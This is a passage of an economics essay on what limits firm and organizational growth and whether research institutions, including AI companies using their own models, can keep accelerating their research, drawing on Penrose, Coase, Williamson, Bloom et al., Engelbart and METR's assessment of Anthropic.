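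In 1970, T. Y. Shen found a slowdown of this kind among about 4,000 manufacturing plants in Massachusetts. Later results are more mixed. Tan and Mahoney (2003) studied Japanese firms that had entered American industries and reported that these firms generally did not sustain high employment growth for two periods in a row. Fast growth reduced later growth in industries where unions were strong, where much of the knowledge was hard to write down, or where firms operated globally.

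Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, then asked which firms avoided the effect. For 118 investments in 79 industries, they compared growth between the first and fourth years after entry with growth between the fourth and seventh. Employment grew by an average of 186% in the first period and 47% in the second. But the investments that grew fastest in the first period did not generally grow more slowly than the others in the second. The correlation between the two periods was slightly positive, at 0.17, and could be due to chance.

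Fast early growth did go with slower later growth when a firm had sent few experienced people from Japan. Tan and Mahoney estimate that for an investment with no such expatriates, an extra 100 percentage points of early growth meant about 3 points less growth later. If expatriates made up a quarter of the first employees, the same extra growth meant about 14 points more. Firms also coped better with fast growth if they had a longer history in Japan, perhaps because they had developed routines that newcomers could copy. They coped worse if their American market was unpredictable. International experience made no clear difference. These results fit Penrose's theory, but the 3-point slowdown is tiny, and missing data had reduced the sample from 324 investments to 118.

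The drop from 186% to 47% isn't good evidence either, because young plants tend to slow down anyway. *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants* estimates that a typical Japanese plant in the United States grows 30% over three years when it is three years old, but only 20% when it is six.

Growth patterns also vary with a firm's size. *Understanding the processes of firm growth* used seven years of data on 10,000 French manufacturers and found that small firms that grew quickly one year tended to grow more slowly the next, while larger firms tended to repeat their growth. A workshop with ten employees that hires five more for a new production line has grown 50% and may not need anyone else for years, so the slowdown in small firms may have little to do with training new staff. A large firm grows more smoothly because it starts many projects.

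The largest of these tests, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026), followed 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. It repeated a study by Andy Lockett and colleagues of 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. In both countries, firms that had grown by hiring, rather than by buying other firms, grew more slowly by hiring afterwards.

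The result held up in another country two decades later, which is impressive, but part of it may come from how the researchers chose the firms. Both studies left out surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year. A firm that started with ten could therefore stay in the sample only if it doubled at some point, and it had to grow in the later years only if it hadn't doubled in the earlier ones. That would make fast and slow periods alternate even if managers had unlimited time. The cutoff can't explain the result for firms that were always well above 20 employees.

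Lockett and his co-authors suggested another explanation for a real slowdown: firms that expand by hiring keep looking for opportunities close to what they already do, and use up the easy ones first. Adding managers wouldn't do much to solve that problem.

Yasemin Kor and Huseyin Leblebici came closer to measuring the managers' burden in a 2005 study of large American law firms. Moving into new areas of law or new cities was profitable on average. But firms that expanded heavily in these ways while each partner supervised many junior lawyers earned significantly less per partner. Penrose would have predicted this, since the partners had to teach junior lawyers and expand the firm at the same time.

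There is fairly good evidence that fast growth often strains a firm, but weaker evidence that managers' time is usually what limits growth. None of these studies gives a maximum rate like the 41% in the example.

### Ways around the limit

A firm can buy another firm and get a team of managers who already know each other. Penrose recognized this but noted that someone still has to fit the two firms together. Lockett and his colleagues found that after Swedish firms bought other firms, they grew faster through hiring. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions by firms in the Netherlands slowed growth through hiring at first but increased it two to four years later. Buying a moderately similar firm worked best, probably because a very similar one adds little that is new and a very different one is hard to manage. Acquisitions only move experienced managers between firms, so they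 don't increase the number of such managers in the economy.

Sending experienced people to a new branch, as the Japanese firms did, gives the branch teachers sooner, but it has a similar drawback because headquarters has to do without them.

Franchising lets a restaurant chain grow using other people's time, because a local owner opens a branch under the chain's name and hires and supervises the staff. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own branches. The chain gives up part of the profit and some control. This creates an agency problem, since the local owner may save money on cheaper ingredients while the other branches bear some of the damage to the brand.

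When a firm outsources production, the supplier's managers absorb the growth. A company that designs phones can double production without training any factory managers, provided the supplier can expand. But it has to pay the supplier's profit margin and negotiate changes that it could order if it owned the factory. The supplier also gains the experience that lowers production costs, and may later become a competitor.

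Software can replace some of the staff who would need teaching. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that digital technology lets firms expand while adding less administration than in Penrose's time, and some technology platforms have grown extremely fast. Yet the Dutch firms slowed after fast growth in the 2010s, when digital tools were already common. Someone has to write and maintain the software, and new programmers need teaching too.

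Software also has to keep improving to raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose a new program lets each manager in the earlier example look after twice as much business. The firm can double one extra time, but then its growth returns to 41% a year. If the software let each manager handle 10% more business every year, the firm could grow by about 56% a year. This is still steady exponential growth. The doubling time would keep getting shorter only if the software's yearly percentage improvement kept getting larger.

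## Why is there no single giant firm?

Penrose's limit slows a firm's growth, but the firm could in principle keep growing until it absorbed the whole economy. Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why one big firm doesn't carry on all production.

Coase's answer begins with why firms exist. A baker could negotiate a new contract with a helper for every batch of bread, but finding out the going rate and haggling over it would take time. An employee instead signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This saves the baker money, but directing people also costs money, and each additional task costs more to direct as the firm takes on more of them. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market or organizing it in another firm.

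Suppose buying any service from outside costs 10 in searching and haggling. Organizing the first service inside the firm costs 2, and each further one costs 0.5 more than the one before. The 17th costs 10, so the firm buys any further services from other firms.

Coase thought organizing costs would rise partly because managers get overstretched and put people and equipment in the wrong places. Large firms may also have to pay good people more, because some would rather run a small business than a department. Better communication can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone makes it easier to manage a distant branch but also to deal with a distant supplier, and Coase pointed out that firms will shrink if the second effect is stronger.

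Even a small loss of productivity from size can keep firms from merging. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), twelve identical programmers produce a total of 59.5 units in two firms of six, but 57.2 in one firm of twelve. The merged firm is only 4% less productive, but under perfect competition that is enough to make the programmers split up.

### Why not merge and leave everyone alone?

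Suppose two firms merge, and the new head office lets both carry on as before, except when it can improve on what they would do alone. The merged firm should never do worse than the two did separately, and should sometimes do better. Repeated mergers of this kind would eventually produce one giant firm. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this selective intervention and argued that earlier theories couldn't explain why it fails. Overstretched managers can't be the reason, because head office can leave most decisions to the people who already make them. Penrose's limit on growth can't explain it either, because each firm can train managers as fast after the merger as before.

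Williamson's explanation is that a merger changes people's incentives even if head office tries to leave everything else alone. Suppose a carmaker buys a parts supplier from its owner, keeps him on as manager, and promises him all the division's future profits. If he skips 50 worth of maintenance, the machines lose 200 in value. As the owner he would have lost 150 overall, but as the manager he gains 50 because the carmaker bears the loss on the machines. The carmaker can stop this by inspecting the machines, but inspections cost money that nobody had to spend before the merger.

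The manager has reason to worry too. The carmaker now decides what it pays its own division for parts and which shared costs to charge the division, so it can reduce the profits it promised him to nothing. If he expects this, the promise won't motivate him much. Firms therefore mostly pay division managers a salary, which gives them less reason to wear out the machines but also less reason to cut costs or invent things.

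Innovation also suffers when a firm owns its suppliers. If an independent supplier develops a better part at a carmaker's suggestion, it can usually refuse when the carmaker asks for a share of the gains. A division of the carmaker can't refuse so easily, and it can also expect help covering the losses if the project fails. Some evidence for this part of the theory comes from Todd Zenger, who reported in 1994 that small technology firms tied engineers' pay more closely to performance than large ones did, and attracted more capable engineers as a result.

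Incentives to work also weaken as a profit-sharing firm grows, even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten partners split their profits equally, and one of them could add 1,000 by working an extra day that she would pay 300 to avoid. The group as a whole would gain, but her share is only 100, so she stays at home. In a partnership of a hundred, her share would be 10. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if people can observe only the team's total output, no way of dividing it fully among the members will generally give all of them enough reason to work. If the ten partners can't tell who added the extra 1,000, they would have to pay the full amount to each of them, or 10,000 in total, to make sure that whoever did the work received it.

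In theory, an outside owner can solve the problem by paying everyone well if the team reaches a target and keeping the output if it doesn't. But the owner would then profit if the team narrowly missed the target. In practice, firms watch what individuals do, which works better for bricklayers than for researchers.

Some companies come close to selective intervention. Berkshire Hathaway had about 390,000 employees in 2024 and fewer than 30 people at its headquarters, and it is famous for leaving the managers of its businesses alone. Its reputation makes its promise not to interfere believable, because breaking that promise once would put off owners who might otherwise sell to Berkshire. But a head office that small can't coordinate much, so Berkshire gives up many of the gains that are supposed to justify a merger.

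### Lobbying the boss

Many suppliers already have salaried managers and scattered shareholders, so a merger wouldn't turn an owner into an employee. Williamson admitted that this leaves the puzzle unsolved for them, and suspected that office politics was part of the answer. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained how politics could limit a firm's size even if its bosses were honest and intelligent.

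A boss who can change a decision gives everyone affected by it a reason to lobby. Milgrom and Roberts called the resulting losses influence costs. Employees spend time lobbying instead of working, and they slant what they report, so the boss makes worse decisions. The company can reduce both losses with rigid rules, such as promotion by seniority, but then it will sometimes promote the wrong person.

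A boss can't credibly promise to ignore employees who lobby her. Suppose she announces that she will promote whoever produces the most this year. When the year ends, she would rather promote the person best qualified for the new job. Her staff know this from the start, so some spend the year polishing their credentials. To keep her promise, she would have to give up the power to change her mind, and then she couldn't intervene even when it would help.

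Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

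Milgrom and Roberts think employees in other divisions may have envied Houston's pay, or that executives saw a chance to cut it. They don't know which, and one failed merger can't show how common the problem is. But the case fits their theory well, since Tenneco would have had no say over Houston's bonuses if the two companies had stayed separate.

Influence costs may also help explain why some companies look badly managed. Powell argues in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* that seemingly inefficient rules can be the best available defense against lobbying. Removing them might therefore make the company worse.

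### Links and layers

Large groups would have trouble coordinating even if everyone wanted the same thing. In a group of n people, each person has n − 1 others to talk to, which makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person spends a little over two hours talking in the group of ten and almost 25 hours in the group of a hundred. With 161 people, talking takes up the whole 40-hour week.

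Hierarchy solves most of this problem. If everyone except the head of the company reports to one boss, a hundred people need only 99 links. A commenter on the forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* points out that engineers can similarly build computer networks whose total overhead grows only as n log n. Going from a thousand machines to a million then doubles the overhead per machine, whereas with pairwise links it would rise a thousandfold. But this works best for jobs that engineers can split into independent pieces.

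The drawback of a hierarchy is that messages pass through more people. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Williamson used Bartlett's results in a 1967 model of firm size, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) explains and extends. In the model, each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the boss intended, and the losses compound from layer to layer. With α = 0.9 and ten subordinates per boss, the model gives these results:

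| Workers at the bottom | Handovers from the top | Intentions that survive | Equivalent workers under perfect control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 729 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 59% | 59,049 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% | 531,441 |

A company can reduce the number of handovers by giving each boss more subordinates, but then the boss has less time for each one. With five subordinates per boss, reaching a million workers takes about nine handovers instead of six. For the company to do equally well, each handover would have to preserve 93% of the boss's intentions instead of 90%.

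The 90% is only an illustration, and the model probably exaggerates the losses, because a chief executive can write to everyone directly or visit a factory. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that extra layers needn't limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when their supervisor is checking on them. By 1985 Williamson no longer thought that loss of control explained why there is no single giant firm, because that explanation assumes that head office runs everything. If divisions run themselves, most messages don't need to reach the top.

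Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson. They argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, because a boss who is slightly misinformed asks for the wrong information and gets even worse answers. Control collapsed in eight of their ten simulated runs. But it never collapsed in an earlier version of the simulation, where the answers were only proportionally worse than the questions. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that answers are disproportionately worse than the questions, which nobody has checked in a real company.

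### Adding people to a late project

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described another disadvantage of size in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from people already busy on the project, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

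Suppose five programmers have 15 person-months of work left, so they need three more months. Their manager adds five newcomers, who take two months to become useful and take up half of the original programmers' time until then. After two months the team has done five person-months of work, so ten remain. If redividing the work and coordinating a larger team adds five person-months, the ten people need another month and a half. The project finishes in three and a half months instead of three.

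But if the team had 45 person-months of work left, the same decision would shorten the project from nine months to six and a half. Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification. It is a warning about hurrying, and it doesn't imply that a team of ten is worse than one of five once everyone knows the job. Hiring could still slow an organization that was trying to speed up its own improvement, because each burst of hiring would delay the projects that were almost finished.

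### Who knows what?

A hierarchy can settle most decisions without sending them to the top. In a theory that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass only the unusual ones up. Suppose 1,000 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve 90% of them. The other 100 problems go to ten experts, who can each deal with ten a day. The experts solve 90 and pass the last ten to a single top expert. Eleven experts are enough to support 1,000 workers, who would otherwise all have to learn to solve the unusual problems too.

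Garicano's theory makes large organizations look much better than Williamson's model does. Workers mostly send questions up, so the chief executive's plans don't have to pass down through six layers. But workers have to recognize which problems they can't solve, and experts have to understand situations they haven't seen. The theory therefore suits a repair service or a hospital better than a company deciding on its strategy, where the people at the bottom may not know there is a question to ask.

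Some knowledge is hard to pass on. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 against economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy, as the Soviet Union was trying to do. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which truck is about to drive home half empty or which shop has stock to spare. It may be out of date by the time someone has reported it to the center. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

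A giant firm could follow Hayek's advice and let its local managers decide, so his argument alone doesn't explain why firms stay separate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to show why ownership matters too. For example, a café manager has less reason to learn what people in the neighborhood like to eat if the café chain owns the ovens, because she couldn't use that knowledge after falling out with the chain, as she could if she owned them herself.

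In the same model, central ownership is better when the cafés are worth much more under joint direction. The model also depends on local knowledge staying local. Hayek's shopkeeper knew things about customers and stock that a distant executive couldn't know, but Walmart's head office now analyzes detailed sales data from its shops. Better information technology can therefore weaken Hayek's objection to large firms, but it may not affect the incentive problems.

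### The Admiralty's officials

Government departments don't have to compete for customers, so they might grow well beyond their best size. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson made fun of such growth in *The Economist* in 1955, using figures from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and sailors fell from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of officials at the Admiralty rose from 2,000 to 3,569.

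Parkinson argued that bureaucracies grow because officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and because officials make work for each other. An overworked official who hired one assistant would create a competitor for his own job, so he hires two, and then has to spend time reading what they write to each other.

Parkinson's Admiralty figures are weaker evidence than his joke suggests. The number of battleships is a poor measure of office work, and Britain scrapped many of them after a 1922 treaty limited the major navies. Meanwhile, submarines, aircraft and radio had become more important, and officials had to plan and buy them. The number of Admiralty officials also grew by only about 4% a year. Staff at the Colonial Office, Parkinson's other example, grew much faster, from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, while the empire shrank. But two departments that he picked himself can't show how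 bureaucracies behave in general.

The figures show that an organization's staff can grow while one obvious measure of its output shrinks, so staff numbers are a bad measure of ability in the growth equation, especially for organizations that can't go bankrupt.

### How large do firms get?

In 2001, Robert Axtell found using census data that American firms do not cluster around one size. If every firm had the same best size, most firms should be near it. Instead, the share of firms with at least s employees was roughly proportional to s^(−1.06). For every 1,000 firms with at least 10 employees, there were about 87 with at least 100 and about 8 with at least 1,000.

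In this pattern, very large firms are rare, but no size is typical. If the exponent were exactly 1, the many firms with 10 to 100 employees would together employ as many people as the few with 10,000 to 100,000. Size therefore can't be a severe handicap for every firm. But the pattern doesn't show that size is harmless, because random growth can produce a similar distribution, and firms may differ in how well they cope with being large.

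The claims about a maximum firm size are out of date. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2002) tested Williamson's theory on 784 American manufacturers. Canbäck noted in a related working paper that no American business had more than a million employees, but by 2025 Walmart had about 2.1 million and Amazon about 1.5 million.

The physicist Geoffrey West studied how output changes with the number of workers, m. If output is proportional to m^γ, a larger group produces more per person when the scaling exponent γ is above 1 and less when it is below 1. West estimates that γ is about 0.9 for companies, so a company with twice as many employees sells about 7% less per employee. Williamson's model gives a similar γ of 0.95, because each new layer multiplies the number of workers by 10 and their useful output by 9. The model would give 0.9 if each handover preserved only about 80% of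 the boss's intentions.

For cities, West and his colleagues found exponents of around 1.15 for wages, patents and other products of social contact. Doubling a city's population would raise the amount per person by about 11%. If that is right, ordinary people can become more productive in larger groups, at least when nobody has to coordinate them all. But the result may depend on the country and on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues reported in 2015 that in England and Wales, most of these measures grew only in proportion to population.

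Comparing large and small companies is also a bad way to find out what growth does to a company. Suppose a company earns 150 per worker when it has 1,000 workers, each worker costs 100, and γ is 0.9. It makes the most profit with about 20,000 workers, because beyond that another worker brings in less than she costs. A rival that is 10% more productive at every size would make the most profit with about 52,000. At those sizes, both would earn 111 per worker, so a researcher who compared them would see no disadvantage of size, even though each would earn less per worker if it grew further.

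This may be partly why researchers have found it so hard to measure diseconomies of scale directly. Canbäck (2006) concludes that the advantages and disadvantages of size tend to cancel out. That may be true on average, but we could also see this if each firm stops growing at about the right point.

The same example shows that a limit on size may do little to limit self-improvement. A company with a γ of 0.9 can't grow forever just by hiring, since at some point new workers cost more than they bring in. But a 10% improvement in its methods makes its most profitable size 2.6 times as large. If each improvement helped it find the next one sooner, diseconomies of scale this mild would probably only slow it down.

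Some very large companies are also extremely productive. Apple had revenue of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year and about 164,000 employees, or about $2.4 million per employee. That figure is high partly because other companies' workers assemble its phones. Apple designs the phones and buys the assembly in the market, which is the kind of choice Coase was trying to explain.

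## Can a research institution speed up its own research?

A research institution can use some of its discoveries and tools to make new ones, whereas building more cars doesn't help a carmaker design a better factory. A research institution therefore seems more likely than most organizations to keep speeding itself up.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart made the clearest deliberate attempt. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), he published a plan for using computers to help people solve difficult problems. His laboratory would build these tools, use them in its own work, and so become better at building the next ones. He called this bootstrapping.

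In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, all advanced for their time. But the laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its ideas spread worldwide, mostly through other organizations.

The economist Robin Hanson used this history in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else, though Engelbart never planned anything like it. Engelbart had a skilled team and understood years before most people what computers could do. Yet his tools don't seem to have made the team radically more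 productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why we should expect a small team of AIs to outpace the rest of the world if a small team with better tools can't.

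Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would have failed, but for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Engelbart's tools helped people write down and rearrange their ideas, but people still had to do the hard work of coming up with them. If he expected a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but typing was only a tenth as much of the work as he thought, the real gain would be 2%. The laboratory also depended on the rest of the world for its chips and most of its other technology. If it produced only 1% of the progress it used, making its staff 50% more productive would speed up that progress by 0.5%.

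Gains like these can lead to further gains and still run out. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% improvement leads to a 10% improvement and then a 1% improvement. By then people are about 67% more productive, and the process is nearly over.

Neither side had measured the laboratory's productivity, and Yudkowsky admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. The laboratory also lost its funding, so we can't know how far it would have got with another twenty years of money. Its history still shows that a big head start and a plan for self-improvement aren't enough.

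### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Whole industries have kept their research going for much longer than Engelbart did. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They defined

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

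The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also includes what companies spend on equipment.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. The industry kept up this pace for more than four decades, but by 2014 it needed about 18 times as many researchers to do so as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of almost 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, the paper finds that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

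The chip industry is a good test of self-improvement because engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. To see what the decline implies for the growth exponent, we can add the effective number of researchers, R, to the growth equation:

dI/dt = c·R·I^(1−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. For chips it is about 0.2, because research productivity fell by almost 7% a year while the technology improved by 35% a year.

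| | β | k if the number of researchers stays fixed | Research needed after each doubling to keep up the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much |
| The American economy | 3.1 | −2.1 | 8.6 times as much |

A 15% increase in research per doubling compounds to about an 18-fold increase over 21 doublings. Chips are one of the easier cases, since most other technologies seem to need a much larger increase in research for each doubling. Research productivity in chips fell fast mainly because the chips improved so fast.

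Since k is below 1 in both rows, a research institution with a fixed staff would not explode. An explosion is still possible if progress itself brings in more research. Suppose R is proportional to I^s. Then k is 1 − β + s, which is above 1 whenever s is greater than β. The chip industry mostly had to hire its additional researchers, but if every doubling of the technology had automatically added 20% to the effective number of researchers, progress would have sped up forever, or at least until β rose.

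As with the chess ratings, the result depends on the measure. The most recent doubling as of 2014 added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did, so measured by transistors added, each researcher had become vastly more productive. Bloom and his co-authors used growth rates because economists usually care about those, and growth rates are also a sensible choice for studying an intelligence explosion.

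### The burden of knowledge

One reason for the decline may be that researchers have to learn what earlier researchers found before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams.

Jones tested this with American patents. Over time, inventors got their first patent later in life (by about 0.6 years per decade), became less likely to switch fields, and worked in larger teams. Inventors also specialized and collaborated more in fields with more to learn. The age at first patent hardly differed between fields, and Jones's explanation was that people in fields with more to learn chose narrower specialties instead of studying longer.

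Some of this could have other causes, since email makes teamwork easier and competition for jobs may delay the start of people's careers. But those causes wouldn't obviously make teams larger in the fields with the most to learn, so the comparison between fields is the better evidence.

The extra years of study can't explain much by themselves. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a forty-year career, a small loss compared with an 18-fold fall in productivity. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of the explanation, most of its effect must come from narrow expertise and the difficulty of combining it. Otherwise, the remaining ideas must be harder to find.

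### Do large teams find different things?

Larger teams may also be worse at finding new directions. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used an index of disruption that depends on what later work cites:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A high score means the paper largely replaced the work that came before it, and a negative score means it mostly drew attention to that work.

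Small teams tended to disrupt existing ideas, while large teams tended to develop them. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it isn't just due to original people preferring to work alone.

The index is a crude measure of originality. A paper with a long reference list has more chances to be cited alongside its sources, which lowers its score even if the idea is new. Developing an idea, for example by building a particle accelerator, can also be as valuable as having it.

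An institution can avoid part of the problem by adding small teams instead of enlarging existing ones. But if Jones is right, difficult fields need many specialists, so small teams won't always have the knowledge they need. A laboratory that hires many people may then produce many refinements of existing ideas but too few new ideas to refine.

### Companies whose product does research

Engelbart's tools left nearly all the thinking to people. AI companies make models that can do some of that thinking, and they use these models to build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures about this practice.

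Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code before February 2025 in the low single digits. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* looks beyond code, and estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

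"Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

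A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how fast research advances. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, the tasks have to be done one after another, and Claude does its share instantly. If nothing else changes, the whole job gets done only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, since people still have to check its work. The ratings also come from the company's own models, which may overrate their own work.

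### From lines of code to progress

The amount of code produced is also a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated how much more productive researchers might become if they produced eight times as much code. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and their output is proportional to the square root of the code they write times the square root of everything else they do. They would then be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If AI code needs almost twice as many lines to do the same thing, the gain may be only about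 twofold. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of around 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

Research also takes computing power to run experiments. Kwa borrows a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if researchers become 2.8 times as productive but get no extra compute, progress is 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times for the same doubling.

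Surveys give larger numbers. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. But people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment cited by Kwa, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI sped up their work by a median factor of 3 but increased its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This may be because they use AI to quickly do many things that weren't worth doing before.

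Yudkowsky objected that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the hard part. In AI research, the hard part is probably choosing what to try. Claude's judgment about this seems to be improving, but good human decisions are still usually better. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for an April 2026 model. On another 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

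### Is research getting more productive?

The most useful evidence is how fast the models improve. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

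The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The index has no natural scale, so twice as many points a year may not mean twice as much progress on another measure.

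Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR (2026) also points out that, because models take time to build, a speedup shows up in their abilities only after it has happened.

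METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. In the formula above, doubling both labor and compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, though, the purchase is arguably part of the same feedback loop.

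Faster progress also doesn't mean ideas have become easier to find. Kwa says AI companies' compute is tripling every year. If Anthropic's research compute tripled while AI made its researchers 2.5 times as productive, its total research input would have risen by a factor of 2.7. With progress only 1.9 times as fast, output per unit of input would have fallen by about 30%. These numbers cover different periods and may not fit Anthropic, so this is only an illustration. Output per human researcher may well have risen, if the research staff grew by less than a factor of 1.9.

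An intelligence explosion requires better models to keep adding research input faster than ideas get harder to find. A single doubling of speed can't show that this is happening, because a new training method can raise the rate of progress once without raising it again. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that three of four measures of AI ability sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Distinguishing a one-time gain from a self-sustaining one would require at least one more speedup, driven by the faster research itself.

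Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. A Claude model now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and in a test on past incidents it would have caught about a third of the bugs. Software can take over some of the reviewing, but testing more ideas takes more compute, which the company must fund from revenue or investment.

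## How close did the fastest-growing companies come?

Growth is an explosion only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. If any organization has come close, it is probably one of the few technology companies whose revenue grew fast enough to look explosive. Google's went from about $440 million in 2002 to $10.6 billion in 2006.

### Why growth feeds on itself

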